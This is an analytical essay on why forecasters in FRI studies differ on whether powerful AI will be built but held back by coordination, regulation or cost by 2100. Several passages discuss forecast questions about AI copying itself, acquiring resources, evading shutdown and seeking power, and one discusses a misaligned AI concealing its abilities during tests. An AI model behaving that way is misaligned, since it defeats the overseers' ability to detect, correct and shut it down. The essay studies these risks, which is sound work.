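# Will humans hold powerful AI back? How forecasters differ on coordination, regulation and the cost of deployment

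## What the forecasts ask and who makes them

Forecasters disagree widely about the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe this century. Part of the disagreement is about restraint, meaning any deliberate limit that companies or states, alone or together, place on building or using AI. Some forecasters think it fairly likely that people will build very capable systems but not use them widely, while others think this very unlikely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people in the spring of 2023 how likely this was. The median forecast was 20.4% among participants skeptical of AI catastrophe and 4% among those worried about it. The meaning of such figures depends a good deal on how the question was worded and who answered it.

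### From building to harm

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually runs through three events. Developers build powerful AI, people deploy it widely, and the deployed systems then do great harm, through human misuse or because they act on goals nobody intended. The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(harm) = P(built) × P(widely deployed, if built) × P(harm, if widely deployed)

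Invented figures of 90%, 80% and 10% multiply to about 7%. Lowering the middle figure to 40% halves the product, even though nobody's opinion of the technology has changed.

Restraint can act on any of these terms. It can come before development, for instance through an enforced international agreement to stop research on AI capabilities for six months, which the 2023 participants had to forecast. It can come after development, when a finished system stays inside the laboratory or goes only to a few approved users. It can also make wide deployment safer, through tests before release, human supervision and reliable ways to switch a system off. A forecaster who expects a lot of this safety work may still give non-deployment a tiny probability, because the systems would still be widely deployed. A low probability of non-deployment is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has a low opinion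 of society's ability to respond.

The chain is a simplification. A developer could misuse or lose control of a system that it never releases, so harm does not require wide deployment. The 2023 question allowed for this by specifying that the unused AI "does not cause extinction". The terms also depend on one another, because a frightening accident with an early system could change the odds of all the later ones.

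Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They would count it as having arrived when more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists agreed in a survey that it had. The definition excludes physical work, so a world with powerful AI in this sense might still have few capable robots.

### Three reasons a finished system might go unused

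Humans might hold powerful AI back through coordination, which means agreeing with each other to do so. For example, the United States and China could each promise to keep systems above a certain capability out of general use as long as the other did the same. Such an agreement would last only while each side trusted the other to keep it.

Regulation needs no such partner, since a government can limit use on its own authority. In June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by the company Anthropic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). (The institute, known as FRI, is the research organization behind most of the forecasts discussed here.)

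Cost can keep a system out of use even when nobody objects to it. For example, a firm will keep its accountant if software that can do the job costs more than the accountant's salary, counting computing, integration with the firm's records, human checking and liability insurance.

For the 2023 question, participants gave a single probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, whether because of "coordinated human decisions", prohibitive cost or "some other reason". Two people could both answer 20% for very different reasons. One might assign 18 points to cost and 2 to coordinated decisions, and the other the reverse. News that computing had become ten times cheaper should lower the first person's estimate far more than the second's, while a collapse of talks between governments should mainly lower the second's. The causes also differ in how long they would last,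 because costs tend to fall as hardware and software improve, while a law stands until somebody repeals it or stops enforcing it.

The causes in the question overlap. A treaty takes effect through national laws, and laws raise the cost of compliance. Some cases fit none of the named causes. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 without an agreement or a government order, so this case presumably counts as "some other reason". Delay might also count. If developers reached powerful AI in 2095, it could easily not yet be in wide use in 2100, without anyone having decided to hold it back.

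Forecasters were asked for the joint probability that developers build powerful AI, that it is not widely used, and that it does not cause extinction. This is lower than the middle term of the chain, which is the probability that a system is not widely used once someone has built it. Anyone who doubts that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 must give a low joint probability, however strongly they expect restraint.

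Later surveys use different definitions. In a question described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as artificial general intelligence only if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, and outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A highly capable system that was too expensive to meet this definition would still count under the 2023 definition, as powerful AI that cost had kept out of use. Forecasts from the two questions are therefore about different events and are not directly comparable.

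### Reading the numbers

Most published figures are medians. The median is the middle answer when forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest, so in a group of eleven it is the sixth. Extreme answers affect it less than they affect the mean. At the start of the 2023 study, the eleven skeptics put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe at between 0.0000001% and 3%. Their median was 0.1%, but a few higher answers pulled the mean up to 0.54%. When people divide 100% among several outcomes, the group's medians for those outcomes may not add up to 100%.

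A single forecaster can also have a median, which is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A survey report may then give the median of these medians. When FRI asked in spring 2026 when artificial general intelligence would arrive, the typical expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Those dates assume that the technology arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event, assuming another has happened. FRI used conditional forecasts in its survey of May and June 2026, asking how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

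A person's conditional forecasts must be consistent with their unconditional ones. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some earlier event at 20%. If learning that the event had happened would lower their forecast of catastrophe to 6.1%, learning that it hadn't must raise the forecast to about 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.1 plus 0.8 × 29.7 is about 25. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast of the main event in this way.

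A conditional forecast reflects what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. The 22 participants in the 2023 study were asked how their estimates of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. Ten raised their estimates, eight lowered them and four left them unchanged. Some took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful systems, and others as evidence that dangerous systems were on the way. Questions about restraint can divide forecasters in the same way, because an international halt to AI research might reduce the danger but might also be a sign that something alarming had already happened.

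### The panels

Several of these studies compare specialists with superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurately predicting world events, mostly over months. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The company Good Judgment Inc. has added others who did very well on its public forecasting site.

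FRI brought the two kinds of forecaster together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The specialists included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the wider category of AI-caused catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

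The tournament rewarded participants for arguments that persuaded others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed its views much over four months of discussion. Experts also gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for extinction by nuclear weapons and by disease, though the gap was smaller than for AI. This hints at a general difference in outlook between the two groups.

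The 2023 study grew out of this stalemate. FRI picked eleven people who had given low forecasts in the tournament and eleven whom it expected to give high ones, many of them on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the 22 participants were chosen this way, the study's medians describe these two groups and not any wider population.

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, aims to be closer to a survey of the field. FRI asks the same people a new set of questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Another 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part.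 FRI invited heavily cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, contributors to leading models and staff of policy institutes. It also let invitees recommend others.

People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of the invited pool and 28% of those who replied. The share of employees of top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for both imbalances and find that this hardly changes the results, which is somewhat reassuring, although weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured.

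LEAP also pays forecasters for accuracy, using proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters their best expected reward when they report what they really believe. This incentive works for questions that resolve within a few years, but there is no practical way to pay forecasters for being right about an event in 2100.

Questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The review also lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of a number already in view) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring remains a concern with LEAP, which shows its panelists historical baselines. For a question on the share of US working hours that AI assists, the baseline shown was 2%, but a revision of the underlying research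 later put it nearer 4%.

Wording can mislead analysts as well as respondents. One LEAP result appears to show that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% probability. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* says the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose it should answer 23%, even if they saw no chance of a majority doing so.

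### How far ahead anyone can see

Most of the evidence that people can forecast world events well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In the forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite as typical, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2023 about the year 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long.

There is a little evidence about the time horizons in between. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On some questions, experts still beat a simple projection of past rates over 25 years, though they were much less accurate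 than forecasters are over two years or less. The nuclear result is more suggestive here because it concerns which states adopt a dangerous technology and which hold back. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, which is a poor description of AI.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so those forecasts could be checked directly. Experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, but taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

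Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the track record so far is little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The misses on AI progress are evidence against slow timetables for building powerful AI, but they are much weaker evidence about what people would do with it once they had it. None of the 38 resolved questions was about whether a society would leave a powerful AI system unused.

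## The 2023 study that found a fivefold gap

The figures of 20.4% and 4% come from a side survey in Rosenberg and colleagues' larger project on why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI catastrophe. They did not choose the participants for their views on restraint. FRI published the results in March 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the work again in *Risk Analysis*. FRI's later surveys put different questions to different people, so the two figures still rest on one survey from the spring of 2023.

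### Eight weeks of argument

The project ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, as an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject specialists, whose tournament forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 were all below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. The organizers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, but three gave 10% or less.

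Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics had extra reading, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned some of these into 33 questions meant to take ten minutes each and four meant to take an hour each.

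By the end, the median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fallen from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Some of this small movement was a response to the news, as OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, and three of the six cited the policy reaction. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public attention made coordination and a slowdown of research look more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after noticing that the original estimate had left out regulation. One skeptic also ended with a lower forecast, partly because restrictions on open-source work seemed likely to make the technology stagnate.

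Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the groups stayed apart. In a closing survey, members of each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms, although some participants complained that their opponents had missed the point. The strict definition of existential catastrophe does not explain much of the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group.

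The cruxes also did little to bring the groups together. The best one was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart on the probability of catastrophe, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by an expected 1.2 points.

### The survey of outcomes for 2100

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of futures, and the organizers drew up eleven outcomes for 2100, which they intended to be mutually exclusive. They asked everyone to assume that nothing other than AI had wiped out humanity. In the table below, well-being means the median country's score on the World Happiness Report's ten-point scale. For 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

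| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| AI deployed, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
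| AI deployed, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| AI deployed, well-being below 4, mainly through deliberate misuse | 2% | 4% |
| AI deployed, well-being below 4, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| **Powerful AI developed but not widely deployed, no extinction** | **4%** | **20.4%** |
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The skeptics give a 90% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 and the concerned group gives 88%, so doubts about the technology cannot explain the gap on non-deployment. Dividing each group's non-deployment forecast by these figures gives a rough probability that powerful AI won't be widely used once it is built, which is 23% for the skeptics and 5% for the concerned group.

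The skeptics gave much less probability than the concerned group to both extinction and a world with very high well-being. Their largest single probability, 25.5%, was for a range of well-being that includes today's level. They expected powerful AI to go largely unused, which fits this general picture of a century without extreme results.

The concerned group's column adds up to 91.5% and the skeptics' to about 78%, since medians need not sum to 100%. This does not create the gap, because scaling both columns up to 100% would raise the concerned group's 4% to 4.4% and the skeptics' 20.4% to 26%.

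A more serious caution is that the skeptics differed among themselves at least as widely as the two groups' medians differ from each other. The concerned group's median of 4% fell within the middle half of the skeptics' answers, but the skeptics' median of 20.4% fell outside the middle half of the concerned group's. If all eleven people in each group answered, at least three skeptics gave 4% or less and six gave 20.4% or more, while at least eight concerned participants gave less than 20.4%.

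Chance also matters with so few people. If the eleven skeptics were a random draw from a large pool of similar forecasters, a 93% confidence interval for the pool's median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, and its lower end would be at or below 4%. The survey is decent evidence that many skeptics took non-deployment seriously and that most concerned participants gave it little weight, but weak evidence that the ratio between such groups is close to five.

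The wording adds another uncertainty, because Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI but not "widely deployed". Four of the other outcomes refer to AI that is "developed and deployed", without the word "widely". If a dozen governments and a few hundred firms ran powerful AI in 2100 and nobody else was allowed to, that would arguably count as either deployment or non-deployment. A skeptic who counted it as non-deployment and a concerned participant who counted it as deployment could give very different answers even if they expected the same future.

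### Forecasts for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study lists four key drivers of the disagreement about AI risk, including how adequately people expect society to respond to dangers from advanced AI. The skeptics forecast less government action on the quick questions about policy, even though they gave more weight to non-deployment.

| Event by 2030 | Time per forecast | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
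|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10 minutes | 80% | 10% |
| At least four of twelve listed US policies under way | 10 minutes | 65% | 15% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body that includes the US and China | 10 minutes | 25% | 15% |
| Enforced international pause in AI capabilities research for six months | 10 minutes | 5% | 3% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 10 minutes | 30% | 5% |
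| US government has formally implemented at least five of the twelve policies | 1 hour | 36% | 50% |

The twelve policies come from a list of tentative ideas that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023, while the project was under way. The international body would need a budget of at least $20 million and would have to check that members followed standards for AI development. People who run AI alignment organizations would also have to judge that its leaders understand existential risk.

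Both groups gave a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 poll, so expectations about public opinion do not explain the difference. The concerned group apparently expected governments to act without much pressure from voters.

The last row of the table is the best reason to doubt the quick answers. Five policies can be in place only if four are, so a consistent forecaster cannot give five a higher probability than four unless the two questions differ in some other way. Yet the skeptics' median rose from 15% for four policies to 50% for five, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%.

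The questions differed somewhat. The quick one was whether at least four policies would be "being implemented" by 2030, with no further detail. For the longer one, the policies had to be formally implemented by December 31, 2030, and statutes, regulations and executive orders all counted as evidence. A skeptic who had first pictured acts of Congress might well have raised their forecast after reading that executive orders counted. The longer questions were also developed from the earlier quick rounds, so participants may have seen more news about regulation by the time they answered.

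The two medians may not describe the same people. The 22 participants could have given 814 sets of forecasts across the 37 questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues had 647 to check, an average of about 17.5 per question. A median of eight or nine answers can change a good deal when one or two people drop out.

Two other questions also had a quick and a longer version. On whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the concerned group went from 40% in the quick version to 25% in the longer one, while the skeptics stayed at 1%. On whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, the concerned group went from 9% to 5%, and the skeptics from 0.2% to 0.25%. The concerned group's fall on regulation therefore looks like part of a general tendency to give lower probabilities after more thought. The skeptics made no similar jump on these two questions, so their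 jump on regulation probably has something to do with regulation itself or with how the longer question described it.

The one-hour forecasts deserve more weight because participants had more time and clearer criteria. Taken alone, they suggest that the skeptics expected at least as much US regulation by 2030 as the concerned group did, which would leave much less to explain. But the questions on testing, the international body and the pause had no one-hour version, and the concerned group's median was higher on all of them.

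### Reconciling the short run with the long run

Even if the quick answers are right, they conflict with the 2100 survey less than they seem to. Most of the measures would regulate deployment without preventing it, so a person could consistently give mandatory testing an 80% chance and non-deployment a 4% chance. The difference between the groups also shrinks as the measures become more demanding, from 70 percentage points for testing to 10 for the international body and 2 for the pause. The pause is the only government measure in the table that would clearly have stopped developers from going ahead, and both groups thought it very unlikely.

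The 70-point difference on testing may also be partly due to the question's wording, which did not specify which AI systems the rule had to cover. Someone who counted a rule for a single industry as enough could reasonably answer 80%, while someone who thought the rule had to cover every new general-purpose model could reasonably go much lower.

The skeptics' low figures may also reflect how little danger they expected to see by 2030. They gave a 3% chance that by then an AI system would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days, while the concerned group gave 17%. People who think governments act only after something alarming has happened, and who expect nothing alarming by 2030, should forecast little regulation by then, but they can still expect a strong reaction later in the century. The question about disabling a costly system illustrates this,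 because developers can react to power-seeking only if a system has sought power.

One skeptic wrote that a finding of self-copying and evasion "likely would lead humans to ramp up alignment and guardrail efforts". A belief like this would reconcile the two sets of numbers. The explanation is plausible, but it lacks supporting forecasts because Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how likely regulation would be after such a finding.

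Differences about timing could matter even more. The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future by 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". The skeptics put the probability of a set of bad outcomes, from extinction to a collapse in well-being, at 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% from 2200 to 3023. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods.

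A rough calculation shows how this could reverse the order of the forecasts. Suppose the chance of an enforced pause is the same in every seven-year period. At the skeptics' 3%, the chance of at least one pause in the 77 years to 2100 is 1 − 0.97¹¹, or about 28%. The concerned group's 5% would give 43%. But if humans lose control of events around 2045, they have only about three such periods in which to agree on a pause, and 5% then gives 14%. So a group that thinks restraint more likely in any given year can still think it less likely over the century. The exact numbers mean little, because a six-month pause falls far short of lasting non-deployment and there is no particular reason to expect the chance to stay constant.

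Some of the skeptics' 20.4% may also reflect simple delay, since several of them stressed the lag between inventing a technology and putting it to general use.

Views on cost are harder to test, because none of the 37 questions asked about the cost of deploying powerful AI. The closest one asked about a hundredfold fall, within a month, in the computing needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark. The skeptics gave this a 2% chance and the concerned group 15%, so the skeptics at least did not expect sudden collapses in cost. The skeptics also gave only a 2% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070, against 43% in the concerned group. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. The skeptics' low forecasts are what one would expect from people who think AI will stay expensive or spread slowly,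 but people who think it will arrive late would answer the same way.

The skeptics did not, however, expect businesses to lose interest soon. They gave a 5% chance that annual corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030, and the concerned group gave 12%. Any costs high enough to keep powerful AI out of wide use would presumably have to arise later, or come from using the systems rather than building them.

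Rosenberg and colleagues reviewed the skeptics' written reasons and held three follow-up calls to find out what they expected instead of catastrophe. Poor cost-effectiveness and decisions by society both came up as reasons powerful AI might not spread, but there is no indication of how much weight each carried. If poor cost-effectiveness accounts for most of the 20.4%, that figure is consistent with the skeptics' low forecasts for policy in 2030.

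## The view that society or cost will hold powerful AI back

The skeptics gave two reasons why powerful AI might go largely unused. The first was that people would notice AI becoming dangerous and do something about it. The second was that even very capable AI would leave important work undone, cost a lot to use and spread slowly. The first reason is also a large part of their case against catastrophe in general.

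### A society that reacts

James, a skeptic (all participants' names are aliases), compared humans to the antibodies and killer T-cells of an immune system. Other AI systems would help them look for misaligned AIs, meaning those that pursue goals nobody intended. James argued that people will respond if an AI does something bad, so one disaster is not enough reason to forecast a worse one.

The argument has four steps. First, AI becomes dangerous gradually. Second, its faults therefore show up early, in accidents too small to threaten everyone. Third, people, firms and governments react because they want to survive. Fourth, their reactions keep pace with the danger.

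The comments that Rosenberg and colleagues collected give some support for each step. Dean argued that progress would be gradual because even an AI as good at research as its makers would have to wait years for new data centers and chip factories. Another skeptic expected weaknesses in any critical system to become visible because testers, ethical hackers and hostile states would attack it. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, makes the related argument in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that checking work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves is misbehaving. They could then correct it in training and use it to help align the next one.

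Blake said the real question was "are we going to commit suicide as a society or not", and doubted that the people building AI were collectively suicidal. Gus thought people would not trust AI to act on its own once it had been shown to seek power. The spread of AI agents since 2023 counts against that prediction.

There is less evidence for the last step. Kim had become more confident that governments would regulate AI after seeing their response to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues also list effective government regulation among the skeptics' main arguments, but the comment they quote for it came from one of FRI's own moderators, who said that regulators had slowed self-driving cars and would clamp down on AI if there were warning shots (alarming incidents short of catastrophe). Perhaps few skeptics had much faith in regulators, which would fit the 10% chance they gave to a US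 testing rule by 2030.

Barnett put more weight on governments in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI safety. He took the order as a clear sign that society would give AI close to the attention and diligence it deserves. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks whether a democratic majority anywhere wants powerful AI systems built. It also recommends institutions that can deal with new risks as people learn about them. This is advice rather than a forecast, but it suggests that voters might not want the technology even if it were safe, a possible source of restraint that the skeptics hardly mentioned.

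Most of these arguments are about making AI safer rather than keeping it out of use. James stressed the value of "very good but not perfect guardrails", and Barnett expected society to solve some of the technical problems without special help. They support a low forecast of catastrophe much better than they support a 20.4% forecast of non-deployment. To justify the non-deployment forecast, a skeptic also has to think that people will sometimes find guardrails inadequate and decide not to deploy the system.

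### Long chains of events

Three skeptics said they disagreed with the concerned group mainly because they think extinction requires many things to go wrong, and long chains of specific events rarely happen. If a catastrophe needs six steps and each has a 50% chance, the probability that all six happen is about 1.6%. A social response can break the chain at any step.

The calculation is correct only if each figure is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Steps with a common cause tend to occur together. For example, an AI able to evade one safeguard might well be able to evade the next. If the first two steps are each 50% likely, and each of the other four is 90% likely if those two occur, the probability of all six is about 16%.

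Teshi, a concerned participant, pointed out that the two groups were multiplying the probabilities of different chains of events. The skeptics listed what had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed what had to go right for it to survive. In a call, Wesley pressed Blake on this point, asking "Why does the complexity save you?" when unforeseen events can be bad as well as good. Blake had no real answer, and said current safeguards looked insufficient and future ones would probably be "haphazard and partially effective". Blake's low forecast seems to have depended more on the difficulty of killing everyone before 2100 than on confidence in society's response.

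### The warning paradox

James also argued that the more people worry about AI, the more they do to make it safe, so alarm among safety researchers should lower the forecast of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the "warning paradox". James added that it might work in reverse, and that the researchers' high forecasts might be partly a reaction to the complacency of people like James.

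A small model shows how much the paradox can explain. Let d be the probability of catastrophe if nobody responds, and p the probability that people actually believe. Suppose their response removes a share kp of the danger, where k measures how strongly belief turns into effective work. A forecast that takes its own effect into account must satisfy

p = d(1 − kp), which gives p = d / (1 + kd)

If d is 20% and k is 5, p is 10%. People who believe the risk is 10% do enough to halve the original danger. The paradox can therefore justify a much lower forecast, but it can't easily justify one as low as 0.1%, because people who saw only a 0.1% risk would have to remove 99.5% of the danger.

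James could reply that people don't all share one belief, and that a worried minority can act to protect everyone. But if members of that minority still say 20% after allowing for what they and others will do, subtracting the effect of that response counts it twice. The correction is justified only if they left the response out, as the concerned participant did before moving from 21% to 18%.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the work will succeed. James admitted to being more confident than the researchers that they would make progress, and called this "perhaps unwise". The researchers' alarm is also evidence about the size of the danger, since people who study a problem closely may have good reasons to fear it.

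### Whether the warnings come in time

For the immune system to work, warnings must come early, people must understand them, and there must be time left to act. Ume, a concerned participant, doubted that they would come early, because a misaligned AI would reveal in a test that it could copy itself and evade shutdown only if it had those abilities, was still too weak to take over, and was foolish enough to show them. Weaker or stronger systems would give no warning. Dean replied that AI below superhuman level would be bad at deceiving people, and that deception uses up resources, so a deceptive system would tend to perform worse than an honest one. Dean's argument is plausible for weak systems but less reassuring as they improve.

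Warnings can also be ambiguous. Blake wanted "definitive proof" of real physical harm before becoming even slightly more worried, and thought a limited incident might reduce the risk by alerting people to it. If governments set the same standard, they would ignore most laboratory evidence and wait for an accident. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that society needed better early warning systems and transparency requirements for AI companies. Her view suggests that an adequate warning system won't appear by default, though it's compatible with the skeptics' belief that people can build one.

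Riley, another concerned participant, observed that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. A five-year delay matters little if AI takes fifty years to go from causing accidents to threatening everyone, but it could be fatal if AI takes two. The assumption that there will be time to act is probably the most important one in the skeptics' case, and it concerns the speed of AI progress more than the quality of governments.

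The skeptics' conditional forecasts show how their estimates would change if society's immune system failed. Their median probability of existential catastrophe was about 0.1%. It rose to 0.25% if AI caused one major disaster by 2030. It rose further if there were two deadly disasters, the second worse than the first, to 0.32% in the ten-minute version of the question and 1.3% in the one-hour version. The larger rise fits James's view, because a second and worse disaster would mean that people had failed to deal with the first. Yet even 1.3% is low, so the skeptics must have been relying on other protections as well, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places.

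### Restraint that starts and restraint that lasts

An alarmed society may well begin to restrain AI, but the restraint would have to last for powerful AI to be out of wide use in 2100. The immune-system argument gives much less reason to expect it to last. A ban imposed after an accident in 2050 and lifted in 2070 may prevent a catastrophe, but it would not produce the outcome in the survey if powerful AI was in wide use in 2100.

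Suppose that a ban begins in 2050 and has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. It then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of surviving until 2100. If such bans were the only thing preventing deployment, a 20% chance of non-deployment would require about a 55% chance that one starts. If the annual chance of collapse were only 0.5%, 78% of bans would survive, and a 26% chance of one starting would be enough. Small differences in the expected annual chance of collapse therefore matter about as much as large differences in the expected chance that a ban starts.

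Restraint may weaken as memories of the accident fade, governments change, and the computing needed to break the rules gets cheaper. The order that encouraged Barnett lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It did not ban deployment, so its revocation shows only how easily one government can undo another's policy. During the 2023 study, one skeptic slightly raised their forecast of catastrophe after concluding that AI tools might become too useful for people to live without, which would make regulation less likely.

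*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay on whether humanity might never build artificial general intelligence, describes both getting everyone to pause and keeping the pause going indefinitely as incredibly hard. It puts the chance of success above 1% but below 10%, assuming that the technology is not especially difficult and civilization survives for at least a few decades. Stopping development forever is harder than keeping a finished system out of wide use until 2100, so this estimate doesn't refute a figure of 20% for the latter. But the skeptics' point about long chains applies to restraint too, because restraint also needs many things to go right.

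The skeptics have some good replies. People can replace a rule that fails, and each new accident may renew their determination to hold AI back. AI systems could help with enforcement, and Kim suggested that advanced AIs would want to prevent the development of deadly rivals. If powerful AI arrives late in the century, restraint also doesn't have to last long to hold until 2100. A ban that begins in 2090 needs to last only ten years, and at a 2% annual chance of collapse it has an 82% chance of doing so.

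### Unfinished tasks and slow adoption

The argument from cost and slow adoption doesn't depend on people becoming alarmed about AI or agreeing to restrain it. Some skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to require humans even after AI could do more than 95% of cognitive work, as had happened with self-driving cars. For example, a hospital would still need a nurse if a system could do only 19 of the 20 tasks in the nurse's job. The skeptics also cited Moravec's paradox, that machines often find abstract reasoning easier than the physical skills people take for granted.

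But the hospital would presumably use the system for the other 19 tasks. The long tail is a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs and influence, but a weaker reason to expect powerful AI to go unused. It helps explain why the skeptics expected powerful AI this century but thought humans would stay in charge for centuries more.

Slow adoption affects deployment more directly. Ash argued that for a really new technology to be widely available in 2030, a consumer market for it should already have existed in 2023. By that test, virtual reality might be widely available by then, but robots able to do human-level tasks would not. Ash added that anything an AI invented would also take time to spread. Blake thought that forecasters underestimate people's attachment to older technology. Some of the concerned group accepted much of this, and Quentin called the delay in integrating AI into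 the economy the skeptics' most interesting point. However, a thirty-year delay would keep powerful AI out of wide use in 2100 only if the AI arrived after about 2070.

The skeptics wrote less about cost. In a discussion of whether AI would speed up its own development, Kim argued that humanity could already scale up AI research a thousandfold but doesn't because of the cost. If so, AI researchers that cost about as much as human ones would change little. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that GPT-4 could already write lengthy programs for a dollar or two. Dean replied that a low price per use did not mean supply was plentiful, since running millions of copies constantly might take more than a tenth of the data-center chips sold in the previous year. Dean's point is a good reason to expect a bottleneck for some years, but costs would have to stay above the value of the work for much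 longer to keep powerful AI out of wide use in 2100.

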